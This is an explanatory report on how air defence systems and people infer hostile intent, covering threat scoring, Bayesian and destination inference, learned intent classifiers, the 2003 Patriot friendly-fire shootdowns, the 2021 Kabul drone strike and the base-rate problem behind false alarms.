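A Bayesian network gives the probability that an aircraft is an attacker. The designer draws a diagram with one node for each uncertain fact, such as whether the aircraft is an attacker, whether its IFF works and whether it answers a warning. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of how probable its values are, given its causes. When readings arrive, the software works backwards from them to calculate the probability of an attack.

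The diagram matters most when two pieces of evidence share a cause. Suppose 1 per cent of harmless aircraft have an electrical failure that silences both IFF and radio. Among the rest, 1 per cent fail to reply to IFF and 4 per cent ignore a warning, independently of each other. An attacker never replies to IFF, and it ignores warnings 80 per cent of the time. Now an aircraft fails to reply to IFF and ignores a warning. If the software treats these as independent evidence, it multiplies likelihood ratios of about 50 and 16 and gets roughly 800. A network with a node for the electrical failure gives about 77. If one in every 1,000 aircraft is an attacker, the chance of an attack is 45 per cent by the first calculation and 7 per cent by the second. A points system makes the same mistake as the first calculation whenever it awards full points for both the missing reply and the ignored warning.

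The network's probability tables are hard to fill in. Roux and van Vuuren put a probability-based model at the top level of their design, but they warn that it needs considerable knowledge of the enemy's weapons and doctrine, which enemies try to hide. They would run it in the background until it begins to recognise an attack, and let an operator switch it off when the data are poor. This seems sensible, because a network with invented tables contains no more real information than a list of invented points, yet its output looks more scientific.

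### What officers do with the same cues

Liebhaber and Feher describe naval personnel who had served an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence. These personnel gave the most weight to origin, IFF and intelligence reports, none of which can be derived from geometry. Speed, course and range were not among their six most heavily weighted cues, although the proximity formulas use little else.

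The officers began with a guess about what kind of aircraft they were looking at, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template, rather than adding up a threat rating from zero. An airliner template, for instance, has expected values for altitude, speed and route, and a baseline threat rating. Officers then checked the cues in a fairly fixed order: origin and IFF together, then intelligence, altitude and air route, then radar emissions. The better the aircraft fitted the template, the lower they rated the threat.

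Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that officers switched to another template when data conflicted with the one they were using. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, officers gave an explanation for the mismatch. They could still change the threat rating, and a single conflicting reading in one of the top six cues was often enough to make them do so. The overall pattern of the data had less influence. An officer could therefore become more worried about an "airliner" without reconsidering whether it was one.

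The size of an adjustment depended on the cue's value. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to a threat rating on a scale of 1 to 7, and 500 knots added 1.8. Doubling the speed made the adjustment nine times as large, so a rule that adds a fixed number of points per knot would not reproduce these ratings.

Liebhaber and Feher also argue that officers were not just summing evidence, because those who looked at more cues did not give higher ratings. This argument is weak because reassuring cues would lower a sum, so looking at more cues would not necessarily raise the rating. By contrast, Ozkan's summary of an earlier study of naval officers reports that participants examined more factors for the more threatening tracks.

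The researchers used these findings to write a rule-based program and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced officers. The correlation was 0.708, so the program accounted for about half of the variation in the officers' ratings. The reported significance level, p = 0.022, implies only about ten data points. The program also gave enemy tracks higher ratings than friendly ones, as the officers did. This is decent evidence that a short list of rules can imitate experienced people on ordinary tracks, but little evidence about unusual ones, where the officers themselves might be wrong.

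### Three aircraft and one formula

A worked example shows how much can hang on one input. The weights below are illustrative and come from no real system.

An aircraft scores 20 points, less 2 for each nautical mile by which it will miss the ship, plus 30 points, less 3 for each minute until its closest approach. Neither amount can fall below zero, and both are zero for an aircraft flying away. A descending aircraft gets 15 more points and a climbing one loses 15. Flying outside an air corridor adds 10, and flying inside one subtracts 10. Failing to reply to IFF adds 20, a civil reply subtracts 10, and a valid encrypted military reply subtracts 50. Ignoring a radio warning adds 15, and answering it subtracts 15.

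Three aircraft are 30 nautical miles from the ship. An airliner has just taken off and is climbing along its corridor at 360 knots, 10 degrees off the direct line to the ship. A friendly fighter is descending towards its carrier at 420 knots, 5 degrees off the line. An attacker is flying level at 480 knots, straight at the ship. None answers the warning. The airline pilot is talking to air traffic control, the fighter pilot is on the carrier's frequency, and the attacker has no reason to reply.

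| Input | Airliner | Returning fighter | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass distance | 9.6 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Time to closest approach | 15.2 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| Altitude change | −15 | +15 | 0 |
| Air corridor | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| IFF reply | −10 | −50 | +20 |
| Response to warning | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| **Threat score** | **4.8** | **22.0** | **83.8** |

The ranking is right, but a single IFF error can reverse it despite the wide gap between the scores. If the fighter's IFF reply fails to reach the display, the fighter's score rises by 70 points to 92.0, above the attacker's. If the software attaches a stale friendly reply to the attacker, the attacker's score drops to 13.8, below the fighter's.

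No other single error in the table moves the attacker out of first place. If the display wrongly shows the airliner descending, the airliner's score rises to 34.8, above the fighter's but still far below the attacker's. The airliner would rank first only if a false descent, a wrong corridor reading and a missing IFF reply occurred together, which would raise its score to 84.8.

Lowering the weight on IFF would not solve the problem, because once both jets are silent they get the same IFF points whatever the weight, and the fighter's descent gives it the higher threat score. The designers would need other evidence to tell a landing fighter from an attacker, such as a flight plan or a report from the carrier's controllers.

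### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army first fielded Patriot, a ground-based missile system, in 1984. Patriot's main task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Crews could fire in self-defence, though, at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft.

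John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that an operator must authorise each shot in the system's semi-automatic mode, while its automatic mode is a form of supervised automation. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few objects at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead. Patriot monitors lower airspace full of aircraft, where its software is more likely to misclassify a track. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to intervene.

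### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor hit the second Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

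The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards the runway. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria do protect a crew against an unexpected weapon, but over Kuwait they also covered friendly jets returning to base.

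A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode of the time, would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. It considered the most likely cause to be a power supply failure, and the power supply could fail without a warning in the cockpit. A crew could use the procedures for aircraft without IFF only if they knew about the fault.

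The battery also had an IFF problem, because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it is unclear how much this mattered, because a power failure might have stopped the jet from responding in Mode 1 as well.

Other information could have made up for the missing reply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners who set them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. If the crew had waited,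 the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. They could not know that, and the same delay might have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

American investigators also blamed the jet's IFF. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but concluded that the rules were too weak to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

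### The F-16

A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that no American was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

Accounts differ on what the battery was doing. Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the crew was sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire with the radar and launcher on automatic, and suggests that the software recognised the F-16's IFF. If so, the battery might never have fired, but the pilot could not have known that.

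Pilots had reason to be nervous about Patriot batteries. The air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes allied crews who had to manoeuvre hard, release radar decoys and call the airborne controllers to make a battery break its lock. The F-16 pilot made the same kind of inference as the batteries. A radar lock was weaker evidence of an enemy that week because friendly radars were also locking on to friendly jets.

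### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18C Hornet over central Iraq and killed him as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Hawley's 2017 account, commanders had by then added a safeguard because they wanted a second look before each shot. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

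Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was the last step before firing, and the first available launcher engaged. Hawley thinks the director did not know about the mode or forgot it in the moment. This type of interceptor finds its target with its own radar seeker in the last part of its flight, but there was no missile to find, and the Hornet was in the area.

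US Central Command instead found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The public summary did not explain why, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though it found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley's 2007 report also describes the Hornet as misclassified. His later version is more detailed and explains how a jet could become the target of a weapon aimed at ballistic missiles, which move quite differently. But it rests largely on one expert's reconstruction, and the Defense Science Board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

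In one version, the software misclassified the Hornet, and better classification rules might have saved White. In the other, it tracked something that was not there, so the jet's speed, heading and altitude never entered the calculation. In that case, the fault lay in the false track and in an order that had an unintended effect.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and doubted that the crew ever knew they had engaged a Hornet. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war.

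### Why the crews believed the display

According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms or to the weapons Iraq actually had. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced, while the British board called them fully trained, and both can be true. The US Army's own board, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley adds that the air defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, including at the stations that controlled a battery's missiles.

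A series of operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the fault in later versions, and training courses and operating procedures did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had strengthened confidence in the system, and crews still believed that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

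The Defense Science Board found similar weaknesses beyond the individual crews. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had shown the will to fix it. Patriot, the airborne radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share their tracks, so a battery could be operating largely on its own. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but friendly aircraft flew thousands of sorties for every Iraqi missile that the batteries engaged.

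These findings make it hard to blame the loss of the Tornado on one careless minute. A crew that doubted the symbol on the display would have had few ways to check it, because they had no IFF reply, no direct link to headquarters and no training in recognising false missile tracks. Holding fire would have meant disobeying their instructions when a missile appeared to be a minute away.

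## Inferring intent from routes and patterns of behaviour

A threat score describes a track at one moment. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was descending much as a missile would, but its route over the previous minutes was that of an aircraft returning to base. Some methods judge the whole path instead, estimating where an object is going or which kind of mission its movements resemble. People make the same inferences from maps and video. On 29 August 2021, an American team that had followed one car around Kabul for eight hours mistook an aid worker's rounds for preparations to attack the airport, and killed ten civilians.

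### A probability for each destination

Destination inference starts with a list of places an object might be heading for and a probability for each. After every radar update, software applies Bayes' rule to all the places at once:

new probability of a destination ∝ old probability × probability of the latest movement if the object were going there

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The software scales the results so that they add up to 1.

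The last term requires a model of how things move when they are trying to get somewhere. Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Jump Particle Filtering Framework for Joint Target Tracking and Intent Recognition*, treat the destination as an invisible leader that pulls the object along. For movement along one axis, their basic equation is roughly:

acceleration = η × (destination − position) − ρ × velocity + random disturbance

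Here η sets the strength of the pull, ρ keeps the speed from growing too large, and the random term covers everything else that affects the object's motion. For any trial destination, the equation predicts where the object should be at the next update. The closer the measured position is to that prediction, the more probable the destination becomes.

Drones and airliners often fly from waypoint to waypoint, so in a more elaborate version of the model the destination stays fixed for a while and then jumps. The jump times are unknown, so the software uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at once, each with its own history of jumps, and gives more weight to those that predicted the last measurement well. Liang and colleagues tested their models on simulated tracks and on real measurements from a drone surveillance radar.

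### A civil air route over a ship

Suppose a warship lies beneath a civil air route running east to an airport 100 nautical miles beyond it. At a waypoint 30 miles before the ship, a branch turns off to a northern airport. An aircraft 60 miles from the ship is flying along the route at 420 knots and 30,000 feet. The software initially assigns a 68 per cent probability that the aircraft is heading for the eastern airport, 30 per cent for the northern one and 2 per cent for the ship. All the numbers are invented, and 2 per cent is very high for an ordinary air route.

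The aircraft flies straight and level for the next 30 miles. This takes more than four minutes and gives the ship's radar about 50 new positions, but the probabilities do not change, because an attacker would fly the same path as an airliner bound for either airport.

The aircraft then passes the waypoint without turning. If only one northbound flight in 20 does this, perhaps because a controller has delayed its turn, the probability that the aircraft is heading for the northern airport falls to 2.1 per cent. The probability that it is heading for the ship rises to 2.8 per cent, even though it has done exactly what an airliner bound for the eastern airport would do. This rise comes only from redistributing the probability lost by the northern airport.

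The aircraft begins to descend 20 miles from the ship. Flights to the eastern airport normally begin descending about 90 miles before landing, at a point 10 miles past the ship. Suppose that 5 per cent of airliners and half of all attackers would descend this early.

| Point in the flight | Eastern airport | Northern airport | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 miles from the ship | 68.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% |
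| Just before the waypoint | 68.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% |
| Past the waypoint without turning | 95.1% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Descending, 20 miles from the ship | 76.0% | 1.7% | 22.3% |

An aircraft's movements before the descent do not help distinguish an attacker from an airliner bound for the eastern airport, and the descent comes less than three minutes before the aircraft is overhead. An attacker carrying a missile with a 35-mile range could have fired before reaching the waypoint.

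The result also depends on which destinations are listed and where they are. If the eastern airport were only 60 miles past the ship, airliners would normally start descending 30 miles before the ship. With 90 per cent of them descending at this point, the probability that the aircraft is heading for the ship would be 1.6 per cent instead of 22.3 per cent, for the same flight. If someone had left the eastern airport off the list, that probability would reach 57 per cent at the waypoint, before any descent, because the ship would be the only listed destination straight ahead. One of the models by Liang and colleagues guards against this mistake with an extra hypothesis, that the object is going to none of the listed places. This works only if the designers give that hypothesis a reasonable share of the initial probability.

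Some systems deliberately exclude harmless destinations. *Attack Intent Inference of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates which target a very fast, manoeuvring weapon will hit. The software simulates many possible flights from the weapon's present state, discards those that end outside every defended target, and calculates where the weapon should be next if it were heading for each remaining target. Defenders also give each target a threat value based on how much they think a rational attacker would want to hit it. Another parameter loosens the assumption of a rational attacker when the observed flight does not fit it. In simulations, the method identified the right target faster and more accurately than existing methods.

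Nam and colleagues call this inferring "attack intent", but their method assumes an attack and predicts only where it will fall. That assumption is sound for a hypersonic weapon. For an unidentified aircraft, it would repeat the error of the missing airport, because every destination on the list would be a target. Even a correctly predicted destination does not show why an aircraft is going there, since a news helicopter, an enemy scout and an attacker may all be heading for the ship.

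### Classifiers that learn from labelled tracks

A learned classifier labels the path itself. Engineers give it many example tracks, each with a label such as "attack" or "transit", and it adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match most of those labels. The engineers then test it on tracks they held back from training.

In *AeroIntent*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a game engine to simulate single drones flying near a guarded building. They wrote 22 flight programs, each combining a type of movement with a purpose. A transit drone crosses the area, a reconnaissance drone circles or lingers to observe, and a strike drone converges on the target. A probing drone approaches a boundary without committing to an impact, and an escaping drone withdraws. They ran every program in three landscapes with 15 combinations of airframe and payload.

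The classifier is a small vision-language model, a program that processes text and images together. It receives 30 radar positions and velocities, some calculated measures such as how direct the path was, one camera image, and written definitions of the five labels. It scores each label and picks the one with the highest score. The scores rank the labels and are not probabilities of an attack.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) simulates encounters between a combat aircraft and one other object of eight possible types, from airliner to air-to-air missile. Its software first estimates the object's type from altitude, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar echo strength. It then combines the type with the geometry of the encounter to label the object hostile, suspicious or non-hostile.

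| Feature | Chen and colleagues | Bhutia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 990 simulated drone flights | 4,000 simulated tracks of 20 seconds |
| Labels | Transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike, escape | Hostile, suspicious, non-hostile |
| Origin of the labels | Purpose of the program that flew the drone | Rules about type and relative motion |
| Accuracy for intent | 71.6% | 93% |
| When the answer comes | After any chosen part of the track; better with more | Every second |

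Chen and colleagues scored the classifier's early answers with Macro-F1, which weights all five labels equally and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier scored 44 per cent with a quarter of the radar observations, 59 per cent with half, 67 per cent with three-quarters and 70 per cent with all of them. With a quarter of the observations, an older kind of network that used radar alone scored slightly higher. An answer after three-quarters of a strike track may also come too late to be useful, since the drone is by then most of the way to the building.

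In the tests by Bhutia and colleagues, the software correctly identified more than 95 per cent of missiles and small drones from the first second onwards. It did the same for more than 75 per cent of bombers, fighters, civil helicopters and small civil aircraft. It took longer with airliners and military helicopters, often settling on the right type only between the second and tenth seconds. These times are for identifying the type of aircraft, whereas the intent label can change from one second to the next.

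### Simulated attackers and missing bystanders

The 93 per cent comes from an easier test than the 71.6 per cent. Bhutia and colleagues call a movement "attacking" if it meets three conditions: the distance is shrinking, the other aircraft is pointing towards one's own, and, if it is behind, it is flying in roughly the same direction. They label an attacking fighter hostile, an attacking airliner suspicious, and an airliner that is not attacking non-hostile. The software's inputs are the share of each second during which each condition held and its own estimate of the aircraft's type. These inputs contain nearly everything that determined the label, so the accuracy mostly measures how well the software can reconstruct the labelling rule. Nobody checked that rule against what a pilot meant to do, and an airliner on a converging course can meet all three conditions.

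The rules also leave gaps. Under the written definitions, an attacking military helicopter is both hostile and suspicious. In one example encounter, the software rates a fighter suspicious until it turns towards the combat aircraft, hostile while it closes in, and suspicious again once it turns away. These ratings describe the fighter's behaviour reasonably well as it happens, but they give no advance warning of the turn.

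Chen and colleagues' labels record the purpose of each simulated drone flight, because the researchers programmed each flight to carry out that purpose. But the purpose never changes mid-flight. A real pilot may circle to observe and then attack, or may break off an attack on orders from headquarters, leaving a path just like that of a probe.

Probes were also where their classifier did worst. It recognised 94 per cent of strikes and 94 per cent of transits but only 24 per cent of probes, and the best network that used radar alone recognised 3 per cent of probes. Each training run included only one probe program, which may be part of the reason but probably not all of it. The software also learned escape from a single program, with fewer examples, and its overall accuracy implies that it recognised about 73 per cent of escapes. The behaviour itself is probably hard to classify, because a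 probe begins like a strike and ends like a retreat. A commander under a rule that requires hostile intent needs to distinguish an approach that will stop short from an attack.

Neither dataset contains much realistic harmless activity. The harmless class of Chen and colleagues is "transit", and its simulated drones carry bombs, guns and missiles as often as the strike drones do, because the researchers gave every program the same set of payloads. The data contain no birds, no delivery drones and no hobbyist's drone hovering near the building to film it. A fifth of the test flights are strikes, a far higher proportion than guards at any real post would see. Bhutia and colleagues do include civil aircraft, but their airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second (about 146 to 204 knots), less than half of a normal cruising speed. Their bombers have the same speed range and nearly the same climb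 and turn rates, so it is unsurprising that the software confuses the two.

Their sensible remedy for this confusion is to let the software answer "bomber or airliner" when the evidence does not separate the two, on the principle that an uncertain answer is better for a pilot than a wrong one. With this change, the number of misclassified one-second samples from bomber tracks fell from 475 to 251. However, the scoring counts the double answer as correct for either aircraft, and a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know which it is.

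Simulation also removes most of the faults that mislead real crews. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the simulator identifies which radar returns come from the drone, so the software never attaches data to the wrong object. The software also receives the location of the defended area in advance. The researchers tested one kind of fault by deleting a continuous stretch of radar data equal to 40 per cent of the recording. The Macro-F1 score fell from 70 to 60 per cent, with the camera still working perfectly. Bhutia and colleagues added random errors to their inputs. Small errors did little harm, but intent accuracy fell to 81 per cent when the typical error was half the size of the scaled inputs.

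Chen and colleagues, who kept whole flight programs out of training, provide the stronger evidence on unfamiliar behaviour. Their score of 71.6 per cent therefore applies to new ways of carrying out a known purpose. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, and an untrained version of the same language model scored 20.15 per cent even though it received the drone's true payload. But their classifier has no equivalent of the "none of these" hypothesis, so it still gives a drone with a sixth purpose one of the five labels. It would probably label an engineer's drone circling a damaged roof as reconnaissance.

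Neither test included an opponent trying to mislead the software, and Bhutia and colleagues say their method does not model deceptive behaviour. Deception matters more for learned labels than ordinary noise does, because an opponent chooses the error, whereas noise is as likely to make an attacker look dangerous as harmless. An opponent can disguise an attack as routine traffic, or make harmless flights look threatening to draw fire or wear out a crew. Accuracy measured on cooperative simulated aircraft does not show how well the software would perform against either tactic.

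Bhutia and colleagues also found that using a standard formula to accumulate the second-by-second intent estimates lowered accuracy from 93 to 85 per cent, because early conclusions persisted after the other aircraft had changed its behaviour. Accuracy returned to 93 per cent when they reset the accumulated estimate whenever new evidence conflicted strongly with the old.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

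The American team in Kabul also accumulated evidence about a single object, but people combined the evidence. On 26 August 2021, an attack at the airport's Abbey Gate killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians during the evacuation of the city. Commanders expected another attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led American forces in the region, described what followed in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published as a transcript.

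In the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell in charge of the drones received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats. Some reports supported one another and some conflicted. One of the most persistent details was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla, which narrowed the search very little because it was one of the most common cars in Kabul. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to be using, and the Americans sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch it.

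At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up there. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. The drones followed the car as it picked up another man with a bag at 9:05 and reached a compound at 9:35. The organisation had an office in that compound, but the Americans learned this only later.

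At 11:19 three men unloaded bags and jugs from the boot. At about the same time, the Americans received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The report would have made even an unbiased analyst more suspicious of the car, but many of Kabul's several million inhabitants must have been unloading something in those minutes.

The men spent just over an hour at another office building and returned to the aid organisation's compound at 2:00 p.m., where several men loaded the boot with items that analysts judged to be explosives. The analysts based this judgement on "the careful handling and size of the material", according to military files obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, but people also handle food, glass and computers carefully. The newspaper had to sue for the files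 and received 66 redacted pages, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

The car left at 3:47 with four men in it. It dropped off one passenger at 4:11, another after driving near the first compound again, and the last at 4:39. At 4:51 it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day, and the Americans feared that it could reach the airport perimeter within moments. A man walked up to the car, and they took him for an accomplice. A bomber might have followed this route, but so might anyone driving colleagues home after work and then parking at his own house, as Ahmadi was.

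KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the strike cell was based in Qatar, but Major General Chris Donahue authorised the attack from Kabul. The Americans acted under the rules for self-defence against an imminent threat, and McKenzie described their standard of proof as "reasonable certainty". They struck while the car was stationary because they thought this would reduce the danger to bystanders, and set the missile to explode inside it. The cell reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one beside it.

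The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. and killed ten people. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, named them as Ahmadi; three of his children, Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10; his cousin Naser, 30; and five younger children, Arwin, 7, Benyamin, 6, Malika, 3, Somaya, 3, and Hayat, 2. The Pentagon defended the strike at first, but on 17 September McKenzie called it a mistake and said that the car and the dead were unlikely to have been connected with ISIS-K.

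### The inspector general on confirmation bias

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a review from outside the chain of command that had planned the strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, had 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Said considered it reasonable to treat the Corolla as a vehicle of interest, given the places it had visited. By Said's account, people then showed confirmation bias, interpreting new evidence in favour of what they already believed. The Abbey Gate attacker had used a computer bag, so the team noticed the similarity when they saw one change hands at the first stop.

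A small bias of this kind can have a large effect even if nobody ignores any evidence. Suppose that after the first stop the odds are 1 to 50 that the car is part of an attack. Five ordinary events follow, such as picking up a passenger or unloading a bag. Each is just as likely with a harmless driver as with a bomber, so the odds should stay at 1 to 50. If analysts judge each event to be twice as likely with a bomber, they double the odds five times and arrive at 32 to 50, a probability of 39 per cent. The error grows if they watch for longer, because they have more events to misjudge.

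McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, since the cell had watched the car for eight hours and checked what it saw against all available intelligence. In the same briefing, he said there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", the record of a person's routine that analysts usually build over a longer period. Both statements can be true, because eight hours was long enough to collect many observations of Ahmadi's car but too short to learn its driver's normal routine. The team tracked other people less closely, so it had few ordinary journeys to compare with this one. Drone classifiers trained without ordinary traffic also lack this basis for comparison.

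Said and McKenzie appear to disagree about the first compound. McKenzie said that it was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K, and that the group launched rockets from there less than a day after the strike. Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound, but that the team was wrong to infer that it referred to "that house and that car". If McKenzie was right about the house, the team's mistake was to treat a short visit there as a sign of membership in ISIS-K. If the team had the wrong house as well as the wrong car, its suspicion had no basis, and its interpretation of everything it saw afterwards depended on a coincidence.

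On close study of the video, Said found evidence that could have stopped the strike: signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that the signs were "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Austin signs off on investigation finding nothing illegal in botched Afghanistan strike*. The drone operators could add context for the strike cell only through a secure text chat. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said also acknowledged having weeks to review data that the team had to digest in hours. Hindsight makes both a hidden child and bias easier to identify. Still, Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* reports the review's finding that officials made their first assessments too quickly and with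 too little analysis. Those assessments came at the start of the day, when the officials had more time.

To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended a "red team" to argue for other interpretations of the evidence. His other recommendations were better information sharing between the strike cell and its supporting teams, and a better check for civilians before a strike. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the known facts pointed to a failure to take all feasible steps to limit civilian harm. Outsiders cannot fully test either view because Said's full report is classified, as is a separate evaluation that the Defense Department's own inspector general completed in August 2022.

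Said also warned against drawing wider conclusions from a hurried defensive strike in a city, since planners of most counterterrorism strikes gather information over days. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that Said's account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. An earlier case described by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, supports that criticism. The military gave a vehicle's speed as the reason for a strike on 11 May 2017, during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Officials who reviewed the video after the strike quickly identified the dead as children.

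## Rare attackers, costly errors and the firing deadline

The white Corolla in Kabul was one of a great many ordinary cars, and nearly everything on an air defence crew's screens is likewise friendly or harmless. Even a low rate of false alarms can therefore produce more wrong "hostile" labels than right ones. Whether a crew should fire on such a label also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do and how long the crew can safely keep watching. Wrongly holding fire can be just as deadly. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet for several minutes without treating it as a threat, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, about four minutes after an unknown object appeared on the base's radar.

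### Why most "hostile" labels can be wrong

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (each one flight by one aircraft) and nine engagements of ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the 2003 campaign in Iraq. It rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

Suppose a classifier recognises 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly labels 1 per cent of friendly flights hostile. These rates are invented, and they sound good. But for each missile there are 4,000 friendly flights, and 1 per cent of 4,000 is 40 false alarms. The share of "hostile" labels that are right is therefore:

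0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 40) = 2.4 per cent

Over the whole campaign, the software would label about nine missiles and 410 friendly flights hostile. Better detection would hardly help, since a classifier that caught every missile would still be right only 2.4 per cent of the time. Nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms:

| False alarm rate | False alarms in 41,000 flights | "Hostile" labels that are right |
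|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 71% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 96% |

The calculation treats each flight as one chance of a mistake, but a jet could pass several of the 60 or so Patriot fire units, and the Defense Science Board estimated the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Those observations are not independent, because a jet whose IFF has failed looks suspicious to every battery it passes. The mistakes are therefore concentrated on a few aircraft.

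The number of attackers is also debatable. The figure of nine comes from the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) and counts only the missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an earlier Army report that documents 23 Iraqi launches. With 23 attackers, the same classifier would still be right only about 5 per cent of the time.

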